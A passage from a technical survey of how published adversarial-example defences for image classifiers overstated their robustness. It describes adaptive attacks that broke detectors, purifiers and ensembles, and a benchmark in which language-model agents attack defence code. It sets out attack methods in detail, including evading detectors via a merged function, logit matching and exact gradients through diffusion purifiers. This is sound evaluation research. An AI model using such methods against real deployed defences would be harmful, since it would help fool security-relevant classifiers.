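3. The gradients it followed led towards adversarial examples.
4. The attacker used everything the threat model allows.

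In their study of thirteen published defences, Tramèr and colleagues found evaluations in which each of these was false.

An attack's objective can increase without bringing the attack closer to success. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives every class its own detector, and one version predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. If the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2, raising both by 10 increases that objective by 10 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its detector's score relative to the others. With the rejection threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

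Some attacks stop searching too early. The accuracy of one ensemble defence fell from 48% to 10% when the attack used larger steps and ran for 250 steps instead of 10.

A gradient computed through a randomised defence may describe only one of its many random states. ME-Net deletes a random share of an image's pixels and estimates the missing values before classification. Its designers attacked it with BPDA but computed each gradient for a single random deletion, and the model kept 35% accuracy. Averaging the gradient over 40 deletions at each step reduced accuracy to 15%. Accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, which is lower than the over 40% that the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone.

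Other evaluations never attack the defence itself. One defence from 2018 limits the damage from changes to a few pixels by keeping only each image's strongest frequency components and rebuilding the image from them. The designers made adversarial examples on the unprotected classifier, passed them through the compression, and found that most no longer worked. But every step of the compression was differentiable, so an attacker could compute gradients through the whole system. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the whole system this way on MNIST and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

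If an evaluator were 80% sure of each of the four premises, and the premises were independent, the chance that all four held would be about 41%. A reported robust accuracy is therefore much less certain than any single premise it depends on.

### Ten detectors

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious images. The attacker must then make the classifier give the wrong class t and the detector accept the image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used their own ℓ2 attack, first ignoring the detector and then with full knowledge of it. Where it made sense, they also tried an attacker who knew the detection method but had to train a separate copy of the detector.

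Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attack that was not designed to evade them. One, which takes its input from the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. The best copy that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from the stronger attack and also rejected 28% of clean images.

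Another detector checked for changes along directions in which natural images hardly vary. This worked on MNIST because the digits are surrounded by a black border, which ordinary attacks brighten slightly. An attacker who avoided changes along those directions escaped detection. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the detector could not distinguish natural from adversarial images on that dataset.

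To meet both conditions at once, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for class i, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when it rejects the image. With N ordinary classes, the merged function is

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

Suppose the classifier's logits are 6, 4 and 1. If D = 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 1.5 × 6 = 9, which is the largest. If D = −0.5, its logit is 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the first class has the largest. As long as the classifier's largest logit is positive, an image that G assigns to t fools the classifier and passes the detector, so the attacker can run the usual ℓ2 attack on G as on an ordinary network.

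This approach worked on two detectors that were themselves neural networks. A separate detector for MNIST had caught 98% of the adversarial examples made without taking it into account. The attack on G succeeded every time, and the mean distance from the original digit rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against the detector that reads inner layers, the mean distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes to the images were still too small to see.

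The same construction failed against a detector based on dropout, which switches off random units in the network. This detector classifies each image about 30 times and rejects it if the probabilities vary too much. Carlini and Wagner put this measure of variation into G in place of D, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. As with the probability-based losses in their earlier paper, no single weight c could balance this measure against distance.

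They therefore gave up on G and used the sum

ℓ′(x) = Σₖ ℓₖ(x)

where each ℓₖ is the margin loss for target t on a network with one fixed random set of units switched off. If enough of these networks agree on t, others drawn at random will probably agree too, and the variation falls without the attack ever computing it. This succeeded 98% of the time.

The dropout detector made the attacker's task harder, raising the mean ℓ2 distance between original and adversarial images from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner count it as bypassed because the CIFAR-10 changes were still invisible, but they call it the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break. The detector would look more effective under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that most CIFAR-10 papers now use. However, these attacks aimed at chosen classes, which takes larger changes than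 causing any misclassification at all.

### Thirteen defences that adaptive attacks had missed

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that included adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and pushed every one below its reported robustness, though not always to zero. The robustness of one defence, which mixes the input with other images, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the mixing.

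The case studies mention three papers among the thirteen with no explicit adaptive evaluation, so "nearly all" is a little generous. In most of the others, the designers had reused an attack from earlier work or built one that was too complicated. One such attack combined four loss terms to evade a two-part detector. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the same detector by making one high-confidence adversarial example, then searching along the line back to the original image for a point that passed both tests. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, which also made it easier to see why an attempt had failed.

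They needed no new techniques, only different choices for each defence. Three of the thirteen show how different these could be. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Why the earlier attacks failed | What worked | Claimed | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | The loss jumps after tiny changes | Measuring the slope over a wider area | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
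| The Odds Are Odd | Examples had unusual logits | Copying a real image's logits | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |
| Error-correcting output codes | Numerical errors spoiled the gradient | Removing the unstable operations | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |

#### k-winners-take-all

This defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer produces 3.00, 2.99 and 1.00, and k is 1. The next layer receives (3.00, 0, 0). If a small change to the image raises the second output by 0.02, the next layer receives (0, 3.01, 0) instead. The gradient describes the loss only up to the next such switch, and a change of less than 0.1% of the input can cause one. The designers intended these switches to make gradients useless.

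Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then estimated the average slope of the loss around the image at each step, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies with noise whose standard deviation equalled the perturbation budget.

An attacker can detect a jump in the loss that the gradient misses by comparing losses at points some distance apart. Suppose the loss is 1 at the image and becomes 2 once a certain pixel rises by 0.01. The gradient for that pixel is zero, but the loss is 2 when the pixel is 0.03 higher and 1 when it is 0.03 lower, so the attacker raises it. Tramèr and colleagues describe their attack as comparing losses in this way, although their printed formula averages gradients at the perturbed points. Both versions respond to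 the trend over a neighbourhood.

After 100 such steps, the ordinary network had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 0.16%. Adversarial training alone achieves far higher accuracy than this. The network did worse here because, as with thermometer encoding, it had trained against a weak attack.

#### The Odds Are Odd

This detector rests on the idea that noise affects adversarial examples more than natural images. Let m(x) be the lead of the predicted class's logit over that of some other class. The detector computes

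m(x) − E[m(x + noise)]

which is the amount by which noise shrinks the lead, and rejects the image if this exceeds a threshold for any other class.

Suppose the threshold is 3 and a typical natural image has a lead of 8, which noise reduces to 7. PGD keeps increasing the loss as long as it can, so it might produce a lead of 30 that noise cuts to 15. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1, and noise might turn that into −5. The scores are 1, 15 and 5.1, so the detector accepts the natural image and rejects both adversarial ones.

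The attacker therefore needs an example whose lead is neither too large nor too fragile. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image x_t of another class and used PGD to solve

minimise over x′: ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

where z gives the logits. An image with the logits of a natural picture has a natural lead. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and a version of the detector with one source of noise caught only 17% of the results. A version with ten sources caught just 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many clean images. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this objective over noise, detection fell to zero.

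#### Error-correcting output codes

In this defence, each class has a binary codeword, and a separate network predicts each bit. The system picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions. An attacker has to change several predicted bits, and the designers hoped that networks trained on different tasks would not share adversarial examples.

The paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where no ten-class classifier can keep more than about 10%. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code applied a sigmoid, which squeezes each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, then a logarithm, a softmax and, in the loss, another logarithm. If a network's raw output is 20, its sigmoid is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed slope becomes zero.

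Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and using a margin loss, reduced accuracy to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when the attack also targeted each wrong class separately, started five times from random points, and kept any adversarial example found at any step.

#### Why the attacks are not interchangeable

Tramèr and colleagues did not try each of these attacks on the other two defences, but the mechanisms suggest how they would perform. Averaging over a neighbourhood would make a wrong answer more stable under noise, but the attack could still produce an abnormal lead. The Odds Are Odd reports that PGD with EOT, which also averages over noise, rarely succeeded against its defence. Against the output codes, comparing losses might get past some of the rounding, but it would take thousands of evaluations per step to avoid operations that the attacker can simply delete.

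Copying logits would not work well against k-winners-take-all, because the logits come from the same discontinuous network and their gradients are also informative only very close to the input. It might work against the output-code defence if the attacker copied the raw outputs, but most of the benefit would then come from skipping the sigmoid.

Deleting an operation helps when the network behaves almost the same without it. Removing the activation from a k-winners-take-all network would give every later layer inputs unlike those it was trained on, so adversarial examples made on the altered network might not fool the original. The Odds Are Odd has no faulty operation to delete, since its classifier already has good gradients. An attack that ignored its noise test would produce the examples that the test was designed to detect.

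Tramèr and colleagues measured a case in which a technique that had broken one defence worked poorly on another. The second defence, which replaces the usual training loss, produced a largest logit near 0 and others near −200, much like defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant had broken distillation, but it only lowered this defence's accuracy from 24% to 18%. The network classified by the distance from its internal features to a fixed centre for each class, and an attack that minimised the distance to a wrong centre reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

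Other methods worked against more than one defence. Matching the internal features of a natural image, which is similar to copying its logits, also defeated a complicated generative classifier with its own detector on CIFAR-10, with 100% success. The claim that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defences partly reflects how they were chosen. When two defences seemed likely to fail for the same reason, Tramèr and colleagues kept only one. A random sample of published defences would probably include more that share a weakness, so a few standard attacks would defeat more of them.

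### Re-evaluations from 2017 to 2025

The same problem appeared outside image classification. Graph neural networks classify the points in a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and an attacker fools them by adding or removing links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) sorted 49 published defences by type and selected seven before running any experiments. None of the seven was as robust as its designers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended model.

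Several of these defences are based on a trait of one known attack. One removes links between nodes with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker can respond by adding only links that the filter accepts. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to build a first working attack on this defence, and three days to build one on another defence. They also found that graphs altered to defeat one defence sometimes defeated others, and they published a collection of these graphs as a quick preliminary test.

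For the latest large re-evaluation, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 51 working implementations of published image defences and asked AI agents to break them. These agents are language models that can run code and revise their own work.

| Year | Re-evaluation | Defences examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors | All 10 evaded |
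| 2018 | Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 broken completely, 1 partially |
| 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | All 13 less robust than claimed |
| 2022 | Mujkanovic and colleagues | 7 for graph networks | All 7 less robust than claimed |
| 2025 | *AutoAdvExBench*, best group of agents | 51 implementations | 37% broken |

The 2018 work broke seven or eight defences, depending on what later papers include in the count. Carlini and colleagues list nine more that Croce, Gowal and others broke in 2022, and say that researchers have broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences in all. In 2025, researchers re-evaluated twelve defences for language models.

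These totals are not an estimate of how often defences fail, because researchers choose what to attack and rarely publish failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues note that the field no longer treats breaking one defence as a research contribution, so papers usually report many breaks at once. "Broken" can also mean that accuracy fell to 0% or only a few points below the claimed figure. The human re-evaluations do show that peer review and the designers' own adaptive attacks have repeatedly failed to catch wrong numbers.

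### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool can evaluate defences comprehensively. Their informal "no free lunch" argument is that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, a defender could stop PGD by rounding the network's final outputs to very fine steps, but an attacker who read the code could remove the rounding.

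"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" gives practical evidence that one method does not break every defence. AutoAttack covered only four of the paper's thirteen defences, and in two cases it succeeded only partially where the paper's own attacks had succeeded fully. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on many detectors.

The argument shows that no fixed attack is enough. It applies less clearly to a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it. If "any attack" included such a program, it would also have to include a human expert with a settled way of working, and then nobody could evaluate defences comprehensively. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this work a program can do.

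#### Searching through known parts

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that assembles attacks from existing parts. The tool can choose among eight basic attacks and various loss functions, including one that copies logits. It can also alter the network by deleting a layer whose input and output have the same size, or by applying BPDA with one of three substitutes.

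The tool first tries these alterations one at a time, using a standard form of PGD, and keeps the version of the defence that is easiest to attack. It then tests candidate attacks on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, and tests those again on a sample twice as large. After choosing the best attack, it searches for another that works on the images where the first one failed. It always checks the resulting examples on the original, unaltered defence.

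On ten of the 24 defences tested, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other fourteen it roughly matched or slightly beat AutoAttack. Keeping weak attacks in the collection helped in at least one case, where a detector missed an attack because the attack was weak.

The tool has a counterpart for each of the three attacks on k-winners-take-all, The Odds Are Odd and output codes. It can estimate slopes from the network's scores, match logits and remove a sigmoid, respectively. But Yao and colleagues drew up its list of parts by studying existing attacks, including those of Tramèr and colleagues. They claim to automate only the trial and error, and in 2021 they thought a fully automated method could not invent truly new attacks.

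#### Agents that read the code

*AutoAdvExBench* tests programs that have no such list. To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still did not run after several hours of work. The 51 implementations that ran came from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose writers had recoded real methods to be short and easy to analyse.

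An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a budget of 8/255, or 0.3 on MNIST. It breaks a defence if accuracy on its altered images is less than half the clean accuracy. The agents in the first version, from March 2025, worked through four steps. The table gives the number of real implementations, out of 51, on which two language models completed each step:

| Step | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
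| Run the defence as a function from image to class probabilities | 31 | 18 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 | 14 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 | 9 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 | 3 |

Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came at the first step, before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. These are software engineering failures, and they are weak evidence of whether a program can design an attack.

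The later failures are more relevant to the claim of Tramèr and colleagues. Nine implementations ran, but the agents failed to make them differentiable, and another nine produced gradients that did not help the attack. In one case the agent wrote its own substitute gradient, which returned the sum of the input pixels. It had followed the form of BPDA without checking whether the substitute resembled the defence. When the gradients were obfuscated, the agents never found the right fix. Giving them the published paper that had broken the defence did not noticeably help either, so memorised attacks probably explain little of their success.

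The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports better results with newer models:

| Attacker | Real implementations broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best group of agents | 37% | 87% |

Claude Opus 4 broke more than twice the share of real implementations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, although the two models broke nearly equal shares of the teaching versions. The teaching versions use real defence methods in cleaner code, so much of the agents' difficulty with the real implementations came from untidy research code.

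The 37% may also understate how close the agents came to the highest achievable score, because some implementations could really be robust. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept just over half of its clean accuracy under PGD, so even a competent attack might not count as breaking such a network. But Carlini and colleagues warn that a success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, since their implementation may have simplified it or used poor settings.

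These agents date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an agent starting from existing attacks on language models produced algorithms that outperform those attacks.

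## Defences based on diffusion purification and multi-resolution ensembles

By 2022, researchers knew that randomness and long loops could hide adversarial examples from a gradient attack. Two later defences were tested more carefully than most earlier ones. The tests included AutoAttack and, in one case, gradients averaged over many random draws, but the first robustness figures for both defences were still much too high.

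### Purifying an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images. It can turn pure noise into a new picture by removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a purifier, which they named DiffPure. It processes an image x′ in three steps:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise, which gives √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the noise level.
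2. Run the diffusion model for many small steps, each of which removes some of the noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9 and step 2 has 100 small steps. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1. On that scale, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attack budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 0.063. The noise is therefore about five times as large as the perturbation and should mask it, while the outline of the object remains visible.

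Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of clean ones. This result applies to whole distributions, so it does not rule out individual perturbations that survive the process. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original, but the bound is smallest when the purifier adds no noise. It therefore limits the damage purification can do but is not evidence that the perturbation is gone.

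DiffPure's results looked strong. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network that had the same architecture and used no extra training data. Nie and colleagues averaged gradients over 20 random draws and attacked 512 test images.

In a side experiment, they replaced step 2 with a version that adds no fresh noise, and accuracy fell to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence more robust, but the same drop would occur if randomness mainly made the gradient harder to compute.

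### Gradients through a hundred steps

Backpropagation needs the intermediate values from every layer of every network call. DiffPure calls its diffusion network 100 times per image, so it needs 100 times the memory of a single call. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of memory, so the full purifier would need about 200 gigabytes.

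The attack that needs the least computation is BPDA with the identity function substituted for the purifier when computing gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this relies on purified images being close to clean ones.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It stores only the final image, then solves a second equation that retraces the purifier's path and computes the gradient along the way. The retraced path would match the original if the steps were infinitely small, but a real solver takes finite steps. For example, if a process shrinks a number by 10% at each of ten steps and the solver retraces it by adding 10% ten times, the result is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the starting value. In a diffusion model, such errors give the attacker the gradient for a different path from the one the image took.

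Lee and Kim proposed a shortened purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker can backpropagate through it directly and then test the resulting image on the full defence. This is transfer of examples from a close relative of the target. Their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, together with the original figure, show how much the attacker's choices matter:

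| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | PGD | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | PGD | 74.38% |
| Adjoint method | AutoAttack (Nie and colleagues) | 70.64% |
| Shortened purifier | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Shortened purifier | PGD | 46.84% |

Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 draws. PGD did slightly worse than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but much better with more accurate ones. An evaluator who switched from AutoAttack to PGD but kept the adjoint gradients would therefore have had no reason to doubt the original robustness figure.

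A weak attack can also hide the fact that part of a defence does harm. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes a purifier, GDMP, that pulls the picture back towards the input at each step so that its content survives. Lee and Kim tested it with two kinds of pull and with none:

| Guidance | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under PGD with the shortened purifier |
|---|---|---|
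| None | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The pull probably preserves the perturbation along with the content. Under BPDA the three versions look the same.

Lee and Kim found that adding diffusion purification to an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, whereas Nie and colleagues had earlier reported that DiffPure made such a classifier more robust.

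Nie and colleagues' result for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 held up. They had reported 78.58% accuracy, and Lee and Kim's attack left 79.45%. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack left 46.84%, which is far above the 0% of an undefended network but far below the 66% that adversarial training kept in the same comparison.

### Errors in exact gradients

An attacker can compute exact gradients with checkpointing. They store only the image after each of the 100 steps, then work backwards, recomputing the network's internal values one step at a time. This requires roughly one extra run of the purifier and little memory.

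*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) examined earlier programs that computed gradients through a purifier by recomputing its steps, and found mistakes in all of them. Some averaged over too few random draws. Several probably had a rounding problem: the solver and the recomputation stored the time in different number formats, so their values gradually diverged. On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error was as large as the gradient after 100 steps. Programs that attacked guided purifiers also left out the gradient that passes through the guidance.

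That last omission mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The input affects the answer only through this guidance, which is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. Without them, the attack in the original evaluation had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives, accuracy was 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

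For DiffPure the correction was smaller. Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% accuracy with ten attack steps and 128 draws per gradient, compared with 62.11% in an earlier attempt at exact gradients. *ADBM* (2024), which also used checkpointing, reports 41% to 46% for several settings of DiffPure. Lee and Kim measured 46.84% with an approximate gradient, so for this defence a good approximation did about as well as the exact calculation. For GDMP, exact gradients lowered accuracy from 24.06% to 19.53%.

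### One try, ten tries or a vote

All the DiffPure figures so far come from purifying each finished adversarial image and classifying it once. But the purifier draws new noise every time, so the same image may get the right label in one run and a wrong one in the next. If an image has a probability of 0.2 of being misclassified in each run, an attacker with ten independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. A defender who purifies the image ten times and takes the majority answer would turn the same 0.2 into less than 0.01:

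| The attack succeeds if | Error probability 0.2 per run | Error probability 0.6 per run |
|---|---|---|
| A single run is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| At least one of ten runs is wrong | 89% | 99.99% |
| More than half of ten runs are wrong | 0.6% | 63% |

Testing each image with a single run is appropriate if the attacker gets only one try, but not if the attacker can try again. Kassis and colleagues call this protocol statistically invalid because one run is not enough to determine an image's error probability. They are right about individual images, but the average over 512 images is still an unbiased estimate of how often an attacker with one try fails.

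Counting an attack as successful if any of ten runs produces an error suits cases where the attacker can resubmit an input, such as a login system that locks the account after ten attempts. A spam filter usually has no such limit, so an attacker who keeps resubmitting will eventually succeed if the error probability is above zero.

The majority vote changes the defence as well as the measurement. It requires ten purifications per image, and the attacker must make errors more likely than correct answers instead of resubmitting an image until one random draw produces an error. Resubmission can still work because each new vote draws new noise. At the 0.6% success rate in the table, ten tries would succeed about 6% of the time.

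Kassis and colleagues applied the last two protocols to a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, with 256 images, a budget of 8/255 and up to 100 attack steps:

| Purifier | Gradient | Accuracy if any of ten errors counts | Accuracy of a ten-run vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact | 7.03% | 16.80% |

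On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255 and eight runs per image, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was between 12% and 21% by the stricter count and about 30% to 33% when the runs were combined by vote.

The stricter count overstates how often ten submissions would succeed. Kassis and colleagues ran the ten purifications after every attack step and stopped at the first error, so an image could go through up to 1,000 runs. If each run had a 2% chance of error, at least one of the 1,000 would almost certainly produce an error, but an attacker who submitted the image ten times would succeed only 18% of the time.

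In a cleaner version, they also finished the attack first and then purified the result 20 times. On the smaller classifier, 30.86% of images got the right label in all 20 runs, compared with 48.05% in a single run. If every image had the same error probability of about 0.52, practically none would have been labelled correctly in all 20 runs. The probabilities must therefore vary widely between images, and this attack rarely succeeded on nearly a third of them.

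Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack using gradients through the purifier changes the distribution of images the purifier produces, and they conclude that the theory behind purification no longer holds. The proof establishes that an attacker can steer the purifier, but it does not establish how far a perturbation within the budget can steer it. The 39% accuracy under a vote suggests that such a perturbation often can't steer it far enough to cause a misclassification.

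Defeating the vote required an attack without a norm bound. The low-frequency attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of perceptual similarity. It reduced the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP to at most 3.13%, even with voting. This is a concern for anyone deploying a purifier, but it does not refute a claim of robustness to perturbations within 8/255.

### An ensemble over resolutions and layers

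Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that needs neither a purifier nor adversarial training. It combines many opinions from one network:

1. Make several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise and small random changes such as shifts in colour, and feed them to the network together.
2. Attach a simple linear classifier to each of many layers, so that every layer gives its own score for every class.
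3. Combine the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts, for each class, the highest remaining score across the layers. The final score of a class is the third-highest value that any layer gives it. Suppose that an attacker has fooled the fifth of five layers:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat after subtraction | Dog after subtraction |
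|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

An ordinary average would give "dog" (4.8 against 2.8). CrossMax compares the third-highest values, which are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so it gives "cat", and one extreme layer cannot determine the result.

The same rule makes gradient attacks harder. The cat score is exactly 0 and stays there under any small change, so its gradient is zero. The dog score depends only on layer 2, so its gradient gives no information about the other four layers until the ranking changes. This resembles k-winners-take-all, where the gradient is also valid only until the set of active units changes.

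Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255. They reported higher figures after adding adversarial training.

### Perturbations that people can read

The most persuasive evidence for the defence was visual. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a uniform grey image and took 400 gradient steps towards a chosen class, with no limit on the size of the change. The resulting image had recognisable features of that class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces something that looks like noise.

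The interpretable perturbations seemed to rule out gradient masking for two reasons. An attack that can produce a recognisable cat is evidently using informative gradients, and attacks on adversarially trained networks, whose robustness has held up, also produce interpretable perturbations.

Neither reason is sufficient. An attack with hundreds of steps and no limit on the size of the perturbation can follow the broad slope of the loss even if the surface is full of small spikes, but those spikes can still obstruct an attack confined to 8/255. Robust networks have readable gradients, but networks that aren't robust can have them too, as did ME-Net, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

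*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports two tests that point to gradient masking. In the first, a plot of the loss around an image showed large spikes, which mostly disappeared when the evaluators averaged over the defence's random choices. In the second, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support claims about the real defence.

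### The re-evaluation and its own bug

The evaluators' main step was to compute adversarial examples on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores, then show them to the real defence with CrossMax. Like Lee and Kim's shortened purifier, this copy had better gradients than the target while remaining similar enough for its examples to transfer. Accuracy on 100 test images fell as they added each part of the attack:

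| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These are corrected figures. The first version, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero, but its attack exceeded the perturbation limit. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output and measuring the budget from there instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported that the perturbation reached about 8/255 after the first round, 15.8/255 after the second and 23.6/255 after the third, with a possible maximum of 160/255.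 The evaluators acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. For the corrected version, they saved the final images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

Fort's objection to the first result was right, but the original claim still does not hold. His attack, kept within 8/255, left a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The two results are compatible because he used a stronger model that combined all 54 layers of the network, while the evaluators had trained theirs with the public code. Both accuracies are about half the claimed 48% or less, and a better attack could lower his figure. The evaluators did not test the version with adversarial training, whose models were not public.

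Fort also questions whether all the remaining misclassifications should count as errors. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model did. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's new answer is arguably correct, and a benchmark that counts it as a failure understates robustness.

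Two selected pictures and a restricted list of answers cannot show how often this happens. The evaluators found that some perturbations in their own adversarial examples were readable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, while others were not. Settling the question would require showing people a random sample of successful attacks, mixed with unaltered images, and letting them choose from all the classes.

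## How robust accuracy is overestimated

DiffPure and the multi-resolution ensemble both did well under AutoAttack, the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, but later attacks removed much of their measured robust accuracy. Such corrections lower the estimate because an attack that stays within its perturbation budget may miss adversarial examples, but the ones it finds are real.

### Upper and lower bounds

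Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, distinguish the true adversarial risk from the risk that an attack measures:

true risk = average over images of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

measured risk = average over images of L(x + δ_A, y)

where δ_A is the perturbation that attack A finds. The measured risk can't exceed the true one, and they call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. Ordinary test error gets closer to its true value as the evaluator adds test images. Obscurity does not shrink in this way, because a weak attack also misses adversarial examples on the new images.

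A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer on a given image. The share of test images with both a correct answer and a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two bounds can be close. One MNIST network, trained to be easy to certify, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test digits remain undecided. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

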